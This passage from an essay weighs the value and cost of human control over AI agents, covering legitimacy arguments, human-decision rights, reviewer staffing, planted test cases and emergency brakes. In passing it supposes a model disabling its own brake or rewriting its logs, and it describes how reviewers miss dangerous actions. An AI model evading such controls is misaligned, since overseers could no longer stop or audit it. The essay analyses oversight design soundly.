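This seems right for the group itself. But suppose a police force has complete control over its face-recognition cameras, and an officer uses them to follow a man he dislikes. This may count as self-control for the force, but the man is being controlled by somebody else, and the more complete that control is, the worse it is for him. Nyholm says we should always ask who is controlling whom, and he cites the political philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work explains what is wrong with such power. On Pettit's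 view, people are unfree when others can interfere in their lives without having to answer to them, even if those others leave them alone.

So the value of controlling oneself carries over to a public system only if the people subject to it share in controlling it, which makes the argument one about self-government. Applicants for flats gain no control over themselves when six officials approve every allocation. They gain some if they can elect the councillors who set the rules, although a resident whose side lost the election may not feel that she is governing herself.

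### Self-government and the threat of algocracy

The legal philosopher John Danaher made such an argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), before language models became common. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. His examples are closer to a tax office that lets software choose which households to audit than to machines seizing power.

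Danaher is concerned with legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to coerce people. Some philosophers think legitimacy depends only on results, and others that it depends on the procedure. Danaher thinks both matter. A court that treated witnesses cruelly would not be legitimate just because it reached more accurate verdicts, and a respectful procedure that clearly led to bad decisions wouldn't be legitimate either.

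He models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. If only results mattered, it would seem to follow that the people best at achieving them should rule. Estlund resists this because a government must justify itself with reasons that the people it governs can understand. Danaher makes a parallel case about algorithms:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
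2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Increasing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the loss of understanding with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve books with books and furniture with furniture, so a new worker could learn where things were. Amazon's software now assigns each item to wherever there is space, and workers need the software to find it. They know what the system is for, and it wastes less, but no human could keep track of it. This hardly matters in a warehouse, but Danaher fears the same development in government, where people would accept one useful system after another until nobody could follow how public decisions were made.

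Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than the general idea, for example that the tax office's software picks likely evaders, though they don't need every detail. In his view, a government that respects its citizens as equals must let them examine and challenge the factors the software uses. He sees three obstacles to this. Companies and governments keep systems secret, systems that learn from data often can't be explained in terms people understand, and each new algorithm interacts with many others. He would still be worried if the programmers understood it all, because power would then have passed to a small group of experts.

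The perfect supervisor is the hardest case for this argument, because the council would adopt it for its superior results, the very reason Danaher warns about. He would say the town loses some legitimacy, but he does not think this loss is always decisive. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax office find evaders. They may also reduce the unconscious bias of human officials, though he points out that programmers can build in their own biases. He therefore rejects general resistance to such systems and looks for ways to accommodate them, including human review, but he doubts any of these would be enough by itself.

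His objection to opacity is weaker if the AI supervisor is compared with real officials. A housing officer may be unable to say why one family struck her as more deserving than another, and applicants rarely get to examine her reasoning. If the AI supervisor kept a clear record of the factors behind each allocation, residents might understand the new system better than the old one, and the objection would then support using the AI.

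*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the government's duties to them. For instance, a household that can't find out why the tax office chose it for an audit can't contest the choice. If this is right, understanding is a means to respecting people's rights. That respect is different from good outcomes such as better roads or fewer mistakes, so good outcomes alone would not make up for its absence.

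Neither version gives the council much reason to have an official approve each action. Residents govern themselves by deciding, through people they can vote out, what the agents should do, and by being able to change their minds. The official's approval of a payment to a gravel supplier doesn't add to that. So the objection that the case for human control supports only human rule-setting seems correct as far as self-government is concerned.

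But the rules must settle the questions that people disagree about. If the council says only that flats should go to those in greatest need, the AI agents have to decide whether a child's asthma counts for more than three extra years on the waiting list, which is a political choice. A scheme that gave the asthma 40 points and each year of waiting 10 would leave that choice with the council, and residents could read the scheme, argue about it and vote against it. The AI supervisor could still check every allocation against the scheme.

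### The right to a human decision

Rules for ranking applicants can't anticipate every applicant, and someone ranked too low may feel that a person should hear her case. *The right to human decision* reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some form of a right to a human decision. Many of the endorsements are in ethics guidelines that give a human reviewer the final say on important decisions such as court rulings and home loans.

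A right to a human reviewer may have little value. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the documents and recommend a decision, which a human referee would review and either sign or revise. At 250 words a minute, the referee could read 1,250 words in five minutes, but an hour of speech comes to about 9,000. Unless the referee had also heard the case, the claimant would get little more than a human signature. The agency would also investigate any disagreement between the referee and the tool, which gives a busy referee another reason to sign rather than revise.

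The strongest case for a real human decision would have to hold even if the machine were more accurate. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) try to make such a case in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They accept that people can currently catch some disastrous errors that machines miss, but they expect this advantage to disappear, and they base their own argument on equality. They argue that in a democracy, those who make a decision should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves, so that the roles could be reversed. In their main example, the jury, a juror who convicts someone of theft knows that he or she could one day stand trial for theft. Because an AI juror could not, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it has robot defendants.

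The dignity argument in the weapons debate was about the person who might be killed, whereas role-reversibility is about the relationship between the person who decides and the person who has to live with the decision. The perfect supervisor's fairer allocation of flats wouldn't matter to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, because the supervisor will never need a flat itself.

Many human decision-makers don't meet this standard very well either. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely ever to claim unemployment benefit, and a housing officer who owns her home may never have to join the waiting list. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require that the roles be meaningfully reversible, and a jury of ordinary citizens meets that requirement much better than a permanent official does. The council could apply this idea by having a panel of residents, including some tenants, hear appeals about flats.

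Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable as a means to other ends, and that AI judges might achieve them differently. For example, one might want judges to be subject to the same laws as everyone else because this discourages them from being cruel or careless. If an AI judge were neither, there would be less reason to require that it could stand trial. This reply treats the value of role-reversibility as instrumental, which its defenders deny.

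In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) also argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A court could program an AI to give lighter sentences, so the claim must be that leniency from a machine isn't mercy. Suppose two men steal similar bicycles. One gets off with a warning because his judge remembers her own brother's arrest, while the other is punished by a judge with no such memory. The first man has received mercy, but the second has good reason to complain. An AI that gave both a warning would be lenient and consistent. Anyone who still prefers the judges has to believe that being judged by someone who can imagine being the defendant is worth this inconsistency.

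The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that any such belief can support a general right. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he observes that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examines its possible justifications and finds each inadequate. He proposes that people should instead insist on better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them.

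Huq's proposal would serve the Nevada claimants well if the main danger is a wrong refusal. Someone who can't pay her rent would probably prefer an accurate machine to a sympathetic referee who makes more mistakes. But the proposal doesn't answer a claimant who says she deserves a hearing from an equal, because she isn't complaining about accuracy. A lower error rate would not settle the disagreement between Huq and the defenders of role-reversibility about what the state owes her.

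One could leave the choice to the claimant. If the right to a human hearing exists for her benefit, she should be able to waive it and accept the machine's decision, as a patient can decline a second opinion. This would respect people who care about having a human hearing without imposing one on everybody else. It would not satisfy someone who thinks the whole community has a stake in who judges, as defenders of the jury may well think.

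### What human control may cost

Even if human control has value in itself, other things can outweigh it. People value friendship in itself and still miss a friend's birthday party to look after a sick child. Whether people should keep control of a particular decision therefore also depends on what they would give up to do so.

The cost is easiest to estimate for an agent's individual actions. Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, L the average loss when a dangerous action gets through, and m the supervisor's miss rate. The expected harm per action is p × L × m, so using a person instead of a classifier adds

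p × L × (m of the person − m of the classifier)

In Anthropic's study of coding commands, people missed 86.4 per cent of the dangerous ones and the classifier missed 11.0 per cent. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and each one that gets through costs $10,000 (both assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy), the expected harm is 86.4 cents per action with human approval and 11 cents with the classifier. For a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day, human approval would cost about $75,400 more a day.

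Other assumptions give very different prices, as the table of extra expected harm per action shows.

| Assumed loss | 1 in 100,000 dangerous | 1 in 10,000 dangerous | 1 in 1,000 dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | under 1 cent | $0.08 | $0.75 |
| $10,000 | $0.08 | $0.75 | $7.54 |
| $100,000 | $0.75 | $7.54 | $75.40 |

Replacing the classifier with a person costs more as the stakes rise, so it costs most for the actions that people are most anxious to approve themselves. This calculation assumes that reviewers would be as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. If they caught three times as many dangerous commands, the central figure would fall from 75 to 48 cents, and if they did as well as the classifier, it would fall to zero.

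A company could also keep the classifier and add a person. In Anthropic's study, the two together missed 10.4 per cent of the dangerous commands, so under the same assumptions the expected harm would be slightly lower than with the classifier alone. The main cost would be the person's time, which at $60 an hour comes to 17 cents for ten seconds on each action. But it is hard to see how a ten-second glance could be valuable in itself when the person usually approves whatever appears. Two minutes of careful thought would cost $2 per action.

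It also matters who bears the losses. An engineer who enjoys being in charge can reasonably spend 75 cents a time on it if the losses are her own. When PocketOS lost its data, the rental firms and their customers suffered much of the harm, and they gained nothing from Crane's control over his agent. People who value controlling their own agents have no right to impose the losses on others without asking them.

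For most of what agents do, human control doesn't seem valuable enough in itself to justify what is lost by keeping it. Nobody becomes freer or more virtuous because a person has approved the installation of a software package, and there are far too many such actions for anyone to consider properly. The argument is much stronger for the council's points scheme. Suppose an AI could design a scheme that saved the town $50,000 a year compared with the one the councillors prefer. If the town has 20,000 adults, they would be paying $2.50 each per year to make their own rules about who gets a home, and many would probably think that worthwhile. They might think differently if the councillors' scheme instead left a dozen more children in damp flats.

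Appeals fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's miss rates come from coding commands and don't measure how well a person would judge a housing case. But if 300 applicants a year asked for a human hearing and each hearing took an hour, the hearings would take one official about eight weeks. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would regard such hearings as a duty even if the AI decided more accurately, though presumably not if people made far more mistakes, since few people would defend human jurors who convicted ten times as many innocent defendants. Because the hearings would take only eight weeks a year, the council has a fairly good reason to hire someone when its last official retires. The new official would listen to applicants and take the difficult cases to the councillors, while the AI supervisor would handle payments to gravel suppliers.

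## What an AI ethics supervisor would do

An AI ethics supervisor is a person who is employed to judge whether AI systems act acceptably and who has some power to change or stop them. The official who hears housing appeals for the imaginary council would be one. Few employers use the title, but some have created posts that cover parts of the job.

### Ethicists, ethics officers and agent managers

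Microsoft created one of the first of these posts in 2018 for Tim O'Brien, who had spent 15 years there in strategy and communications. According to Davenport's *What does an AI ethicist do?*, his preparation in ethics consisted of some business-law classes and a Jesuit high school education. O'Brien gave speeches, met customers and led research into how attitudes to privacy differ between countries. He called the job "advocacy and evangelism". In *Why you should hire a chief AI ethics officer*, Minevich and Rossi (2021) urged other companies to appoint someone who understood AI, social science and business strategy.

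Governments have described the job in more detail. In 2023 a working group of the Digital Government Exchange, a forum for governments' digital agencies, produced a set of job descriptions for AI ethicists. GovTech's *DGX Working Groups 2023* (2023) lists them as an "MVP", a software term for a first version with just enough in it to try out. The UK civil service had published its own description a year earlier and has since expanded it. Government Digital and Data's *Data and artificial intelligence ethicist* now sets out four levels, from a junior who helps to summarise research to a head of ethics who sets standards. At every level the ethicist advises, explains and mediates, but stopping a system is not among the duties. The required skills include social science and "applied empathy".

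A government ethicist may rarely look at an AI's individual decisions. Government Digital Service's *Data and AI Ethicist* (2025) advertised three posts at £56,070 to £70,219. Two of the ethicists would run the standard under which public bodies publish details of their algorithms, and the third would write guidelines and chair a network of colleagues. The Australian government also needs an executive to run its planned AI review committee, with duties that include advice and ministerial briefings, according to iTnews' *DTA seeks federal AI oversight committee lead*.

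Companies that have such a person sometimes give them more influence. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) describes how a chief AI ethics officer and a council of senior executives at Boston Consulting Group oversee the review of every high-risk project. But the role has not become common outside the large technology vendors, according to Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers*, and its interviewees disagree about how much power the role needs. Gopinath Polavarapu, an executive at the software company Jaggaer, wants the ethics lead to report to the chief executive, the risk committee or the board, and to be able to pause any model that threatens fairness or safety. Brandon Purcell, an analyst at Forrester, would give a vice-president a say in whether each system goes live.

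Frank Buytendijk of the research firm Gartner prefers an advisory board that can't block anything, because managers won't bring it their dilemmas if they might lose control of their projects. The boards he has asked say that managers essentially never ignore their recommendations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because managers who volunteer a dilemma are probably willing to take advice, and boards don't know about projects that nobody brings to them.

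The people who supervise agents day to day have quite different jobs. Calltree's *AI Operations Analyst* is "the human supervisor behind our AI agents", who listens to live customer calls and takes over when the agent has trouble. Marcura's *AI Agent Manager, Operations* (2026) builds agents for a company in Dubai, persuades colleagues to use them and measures the results. Other jobs advertised in 2026 combine monitoring with repair. Virtual Vocations' *AI Support Operations Supervisor* (2026) manages incidents and escalates technical problems, and its *AI Agent Manager* (2026) audits agents and sets testing standards.

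| Post | Main work | Background | Place in the organisation | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government ethicist | Advice, guidance and standards | Policy, ethics and social science | Advertised posts are in a central data office | None listed |
| Corporate ethics lead, as Polavarapu describes it | Judging fairness and explainability | Law, social science, data science and ethics | Under the chief executive, risk committee or board | Can pause any model |
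| Marcura agent manager | Building, deploying and measuring agents | 3 to 5 years in operations or similar work | Reports results to operations leaders | None listed |
| Calltree analyst | Watching live calls and taking over | Recent graduate in any subject | Works directly with engineers | Can take over a call |

The ethicists in government can judge a system but not stop it. Calltree's analyst can interrupt an agent, but her job is to make each call succeed, not to ask whether the company should use an agent for such calls. Marcura's manager needs to be able to bring about change "without formal authority". Of the four, only the corporate lead fits the definition of an AI ethics supervisor, and that row describes what one executive thinks the job should be.

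### How common such posts are

Job adverts suggest that these posts are very rare. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the jobs site, searched adverts in 22 countries for terms such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics" and "AI governance". These terms appeared in 0.9 per cent of adverts related to AI, up from almost none in 2019. Indeed Hiring Lab also found that 4.2 per cent of all adverts mentioned AI by the end of 2025. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 4 adverts in every 10,000, though the figures come from different months and may not cover the same countries. This probably overstates the number of such posts, because an advert for an ordinary lawyer or programmer counts if it mentions responsible AI in one line.

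The IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy, surveyed more than 670 people in spring 2024. Fuelle and Sentinella report that 77 per cent of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance, but only 8 per cent were recruiting a specialist in it. Yet just 10 respondents expected to need no more people for the work in the following year. Organisations probably recruit few specialists because they mostly give the work to existing staff, often in privacy, legal or compliance teams. People who respond to such a survey are likely to take more interest in governance than most companies do.

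Job adverts that mention skills with AI agents are more common. *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, by Hatton and Lowney, reports that Lightcast, a labour-market analytics company, counted over 86,000 of them in 2025. But most of the demand was for engineers to build agents, and new titles such as "AI orchestrator" were exceptions. None of these sources counts supervisors of agents separately, so their number is unknown.

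### A working week

Suppose an energy supplier uses 200 agents to deal with customers who owe it money. The agents can grant refunds, set up repayment plans and pass debts to a collection agency. An AI supervisor checks every action and flags the doubtful ones for people to decide on. The company has also hired an ethics supervisor, who leads a small team of reviewers.

On Monday she works on the rules. The agents have been passing debts to collectors after 90 days, even when customers have just lost their jobs. An AI could draft a kinder rule and test it on last year's accounts to show whom it would have helped and what it would have cost. Someone still has to decide how much money the company should give up for those customers. A person should make that decision because the directors have to justify the policy to customers and regulators, and they can hardly do that if nobody at the company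 chose it. This reason differs slightly from the one for the council, because customers didn't elect the directors.

Each day she decides the escalated cases that her reviewers find hardest. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight, gives an example from recruitment in a podcast by the Oxford Internet Institute. An AI system proposes to interview four of ten male applicants and three of ten female ones. Its developer requires the less successful group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the other's. The ratio here is 75 per cent, which breaks the rule, and inviting one more woman would raise it to 100. But a reviewer might reasonably think that three against four is fair enough.

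An AI can do that calculation and recommend a decision. In *How to run a company* (Oreskovic, 2026), Diya Jolly of the accounting-software company Xero says that it becomes really hard to take people out of the loop when a decision requires judgement. That seems right when reasonable people disagree and somebody has to defend the choice. However, many flagged cases are only missing a fact, such as whether a customer's payment has arrived. Once tests show that an AI finds the fact reliably, the company has little reason to keep people on those cases.

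Auditing means reading a random sample of the actions that the AI supervisor allowed. A second AI could read far more of them, but it might overlook the same things as the first. That is the only reason to use people here, and it would disappear if a second AI proved better than people at catching what the supervisor missed. For now, the company could have the second AI read thousands of actions and people read about a hundred, then look closely at any case where they disagree.

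An AI can take complaints at any time and in most languages. In the same podcast, Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture describes an insurer that used agents to help customers whose first language wasn't English. The customers got help faster than before, and independent AI systems checked whether the agents had understood them. Making those customers wait for a person at every stage would serve them badly. The case for a person is strongest at the end, when a customer has had the machine's answer and still objects. She may feel she is owed a hearing by someone who could be in her position, such as an ethics supervisor who has also paid energy bills.

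On Thursday the supervisor reviews an incident in which an agent sent 40 customers to debt collectors over bills they had already paid. An AI could reconstruct the events from the logs in minutes. But the cause may be that a manager shortened the wait for payment records to improve the quarter's figures, and he may not want to discuss it. The reviewer needs enough authority to question him and get the change reversed. The company could order managers to answer an AI's questions, but someone would still have to be accountable if the review spared a senior manager. Virtual Vocations' *Senior Manager, AI Operations* (2026) includes incident review among the manager's duties, and the manager has to see each review through to corrective action.

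On Friday she tests the AI supervisor on actions for which she already knows the correct judgment. An AI can write thousands of these test cases, but someone has to choose which mistakes matter most and keep the answers from the system's developers. It would also be unwise to let the same model write and take the test, because it may leave out cases it doesn't understand.

### How many reviewers the company needs

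The figures in this staffing example are illustrative. Each of the 200 agents takes 150 consequential actions a day, or 30,000 in total. The AI supervisor flags 0.5 per cent of them, or 150, for review. The reviewers also sample 0.5 per cent of the remaining 29,850, or about 149. At six minutes each, these 299 cases take about 30 hours. A reviewer who has meetings, breaks and other work might manage five effective hours a day, so the company needs six reviewers. It would need 600 people to review every action.

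The number of reviewers depends heavily on how much the AI supervisor flags.

| Flag rate | Flagged per day | Sampled per day | Hours of review | Reviewers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25% | 75 | 150 | 22 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 150 | 149 | 30 | 6 |
| 1% | 300 | 149 | 45 | 9 |
| 2% | 600 | 147 | 75 | 15 |

If the flag rate doubles to 1 per cent, perhaps because the company has updated its agents or a price rise has put more customers in debt, the work grows by half. The company can't train three new reviewers overnight. The existing six could keep up by spending four minutes on each case instead of six, or they could let the cases pile up while customers wait.

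They could also drop the random sample, since the 300 flagged cases alone would take exactly the 30 hours they have. The company would then stop checking what its AI supervisor misses just when something has changed. This is still the most tempting choice, because nobody is waiting for the result of an audit. A sensible employer would protect the sample and plan for extra reviewers in advance, for instance by training staff in other departments.

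Even the full sample could miss a low rate of bad actions. In 20 working days the reviewers would read about 2,985 actions that the AI supervisor had allowed. If they found nothing wrong with any of them, the true rate of bad actions could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 30 customers wronged every day.

### Planted test cases

Reviewers may also miss bad actions in the sample. To measure how often this happens, the company can plant cases with known answers among the real ones. For example, it might copy a real request to pass on a debt and alter the copied record to show that the customer paid last week. A reviewer who approves the request has missed the error. The software ensures that this approval doesn't affect the customer.

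The number of planted cases determines how precisely the company can estimate the catch rate, the share of bad actions that reviewers stop. For a 95 per cent confidence interval, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of cases, p is the true catch rate and d is the margin of error. The company doesn't know p, so it assumes the value that requires the most cases, which is 50 per cent. For a margin of ten percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. If reviewers caught 48 of the 96, their true rate would probably lie between 40 and 60 per cent. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many cases, about 384.

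If each of the six reviewers gets one planted case a day, the team reaches 96 cases in 16 working days. This takes the team a total of 36 minutes a day. An individual reviewer needs 96 working days, or more than four months, to reach the same number. After one month and 20 cases, the margin of error for one person can be as wide as 22 points, so monthly rankings of the reviewers would mostly reflect chance.

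The cases have to vary, because 96 versions of the same wrong refund would mainly test whether reviewers can spot that refund. The company should also plant harmless cases that look odd, to measure false alarms. Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. If the AI supervisor gets the same cases, the company can also see which mistakes both the AI and the reviewers miss.

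Laux would like researchers to test every oversight policy in a similar way before anyone relies on it, but he concedes that this is slow and expensive. Once a review system is running, planted cases are probably the cheapest serious test of it.

### Taking the blame

A company might do none of this and still benefit from having a supervisor, because it would have someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly blame someone who had little control over what an automated system did. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

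Laux illustrates the idea with a 2018 crash in Arizona, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a person crossing the street. A safety driver was there to take over if necessary, but she was streaming a television talent show on her phone. She bore the legal responsibility and, according to Laux, all of the blame. He doesn't excuse her, but he asks why Uber let her have a phone in the car, and why anyone would design a job that consists of watching a car drive itself well all day.

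The driver's case doesn't clearly fit Elish's definition, since she could have watched the road. A reviewer at the energy company would have a better excuse. Suppose she has four minutes for each case and approves a repayment plan that leaves a family without heating. She could have rejected it, but somebody else set the time limit and decided that the screen would show the debt and not the medical note. If the incident review blames only her, the company will discipline her and leave the screen unchanged. To prevent this, the review could begin with who set the workload and what information she had.

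Targets can cause the same failure without any accident. Marcura judges its agents by adoption, accuracy, throughput, exceptions and return on investment, and the manager who reports these figures also builds the agents. An agent that sends fewer cases to people will look better on throughput and exceptions, whether it has become more reliable or just less cautious. Even an honest manager may be slow to conclude that an agent she spent three months building should be switched off. Reviewers with a daily quota have a similar incentive to approve, because a rejection usually takes longer to write up.

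A supervisor can also depend too much on the team she is judging. If the head of operations decides her pay, and his engineers supply her logs and choose which changes she hears about, she can disagree with them only as far as they allow. But Calltree's analyst, who works closely with the engineers, can report a fault in the morning and perhaps hear the difference by the afternoon, while a supervisor in a distant ethics department might take weeks to learn that the fault existed. So the company may want some reviewers near the engineers, as long as somebody outside operations sets their pay and can read the logs directly.

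### Protecting the supervisor's independence

European law already protects one kind of internal critic, the data protection officer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, many organisations must appoint one to advise on the use of personal data and monitor compliance. The employer may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may not hold another job that creates a conflict of interest. Marcura both builds agents and reports on them, which would be hard to reconcile with a conflict-of-interest rule like this one.

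These protections would suit an AI ethics supervisor, and some companies already treat the two roles as one. Computer Weekly cites a survey for the software company Dastra in which 51 per cent of organisations saw AI compliance as the data protection officer's job. Purcell doubts that most such officers know enough about AI to ask the right questions. Another weakness of the model is that the officer advises and monitors but can't order the company to stop.

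Legal protection also doesn't guarantee a budget. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals by ISACA, a professional association for people who work in technology audit and security, the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier, and 43 per cent of respondents considered their budget too small. This suggests that a company can weaken a supervisor without dismissing her, by not replacing staff who leave. It doesn't show that the European rule has failed, because the respondents work all over the world, many presumably outside the regulation's reach.

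Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has focused on the power to stop a model. In October 2026, he argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that companies should treat a model like any capable insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. They should therefore "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", and the controls on what a model may do should sit outside it. He accepts that models can test one another, but warns that a company can end up with "nested black boxes", where one opaque model watches another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that his seven rules include an emergency brake, which would let an authorised person stop a model at any time, even mid-task. He also calls for tamper-proof logs and independent audits, among other things, according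 to Free Press Journal's *Assume AI Models Are Compromised*.

Nadella's company sells both AI and security software, but his argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A brake the model could disable would be worthless, and so would a log it could rewrite. The same reasoning applies to the people who run the agents. If the operations team can edit the logs or overrule the brake, the ethics supervisor is no more independent of that team than a model's own safeguards are of the model.

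It matters whom the company authorises to stop its agents. A security engineer would stop a hacked agent, but might see nothing wrong with one that faithfully carried out a cruel debt policy. The ethics supervisor would be more likely to object to the policy, but if she can act only by stopping all 200 agents, thousands of customers will wait for refunds and repayment plans. She may never be sure enough to do that.

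A narrower power would be easier to use. The company could let her suspend one kind of action, such as passing debts to collectors, for 48 hours. The board would then have to uphold the suspension or explain in writing why it lifted it. A mistaken suspension would delay referrals by two days. If she also had the data protection officer's security from dismissal, she would have both the power to stop an agent and protection from people who objected. Neither the European rule nor Nadella's brake provides both. She couldn't act in time to stop harm that takes nine seconds, so the company would still need automatic limits.

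### Whether supervision will replace the jobs that agents take

Some companies and consultants expect supervising agents to become a lasting occupation. Sogeti Labs, part of a technology consultancy, describes the agent manager's role as "durable" and "not a temporary bridge job until AI gets better", arguing that companies can add agents faster than they can add oversight. That is a good reason to expect more supervision, but people won't necessarily do it. If agents multiply faster than companies can hire supervisors, companies have more reason to automate the supervision.

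Companies have already begun to automate supervision. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, told Oreskovic, "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops." As part of their meta-work, employees at Anthropic build agents that sort other agents' requests. Index Ventures, an investment firm, lists a job managing engineers who build software to monitor and improve agents. That job is in supervision, but if the engineers do their work well, their customers will need fewer people to watch agents.

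Suppose the energy supplier's 200 agents do the work of 50 former employees, a figure that is again only illustrative. Supervising the agents creates seven jobs, for six reviewers and the ethics supervisor. To employ all 50 people in supervision, the company would need them to spend 250 hours a day reviewing 2,500 actions, or one in twelve, instead of the current one in a hundred. It would then save no labour by using the agents, and would have little reason to keep them unless they did the work better or did more of it.

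Agents may take on so much new work that reviewing even a small share of their actions would still employ many people, but supervision need not grow in proportion. If the company expanded to 2,000 agents and a better AI supervisor flagged 0.05 per cent of their actions instead of 0.5, there would still be 150 flagged cases a day. The random sample need not grow either, because its precision depends almost entirely on how many actions the reviewers read, rather than how many the agents take. If the agents all did similar work, the same six people could supervise ten times as many of them.

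Labour-market data don't yet support the optimistic claim. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites LinkedIn's count of 1.3 million new AI roles and more than 600,000 data-centre jobs, but its example of a new AI role is the AI engineer, who builds systems. Overall hiring is also nearly 20 per cent below its pre-pandemic level. The Forum attributes the slowdown largely to economic uncertainty and monetary policy, so these figures don't show that agents caused it.

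Some of the ethics supervisor's duties will probably last longer than others. Better AI will reduce the need for people to audit samples and decide routine cases, but it won't remove the reasons for having people set the rules and hear final appeals if those reasons don't depend on accuracy. The hearings might create a few jobs. If one in 1,000 of the supplier's actions led to a half-hour hearing, there would be 30 hearings a day, enough work for three people. A law that guaranteed such hearings could create jobs across many industries, though still far fewer than 50 at this supplier.

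Laux predicts, more plausibly, that perhaps all of us will oversee AI in some form as part of our own work. Hatton and Lowney consider it equally likely that working with agents will become a separate occupation or be absorbed into existing ones, as email was, since nobody now works as an "Email Writer". An accountant who spends two hours a day checking an agent's entries is still an accountant, so her supervision doesn't make up for anyone's lost job, and it may well take the place of the work she liked.

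Laux also hopes that people will still find such work meaningful. Each of the energy supplier's reviewers would read about 50 cases a day, most of them unremarkable. Calltree warns applicants that "some days will feel repetitive", but Calltree's analysts at least talk to customers and solve some of the problems themselves, which gives them practice at the work they supervise. The energy supplier could also have each reviewer spend a day a week hearing complaints, so that they meet the people behind the cases.
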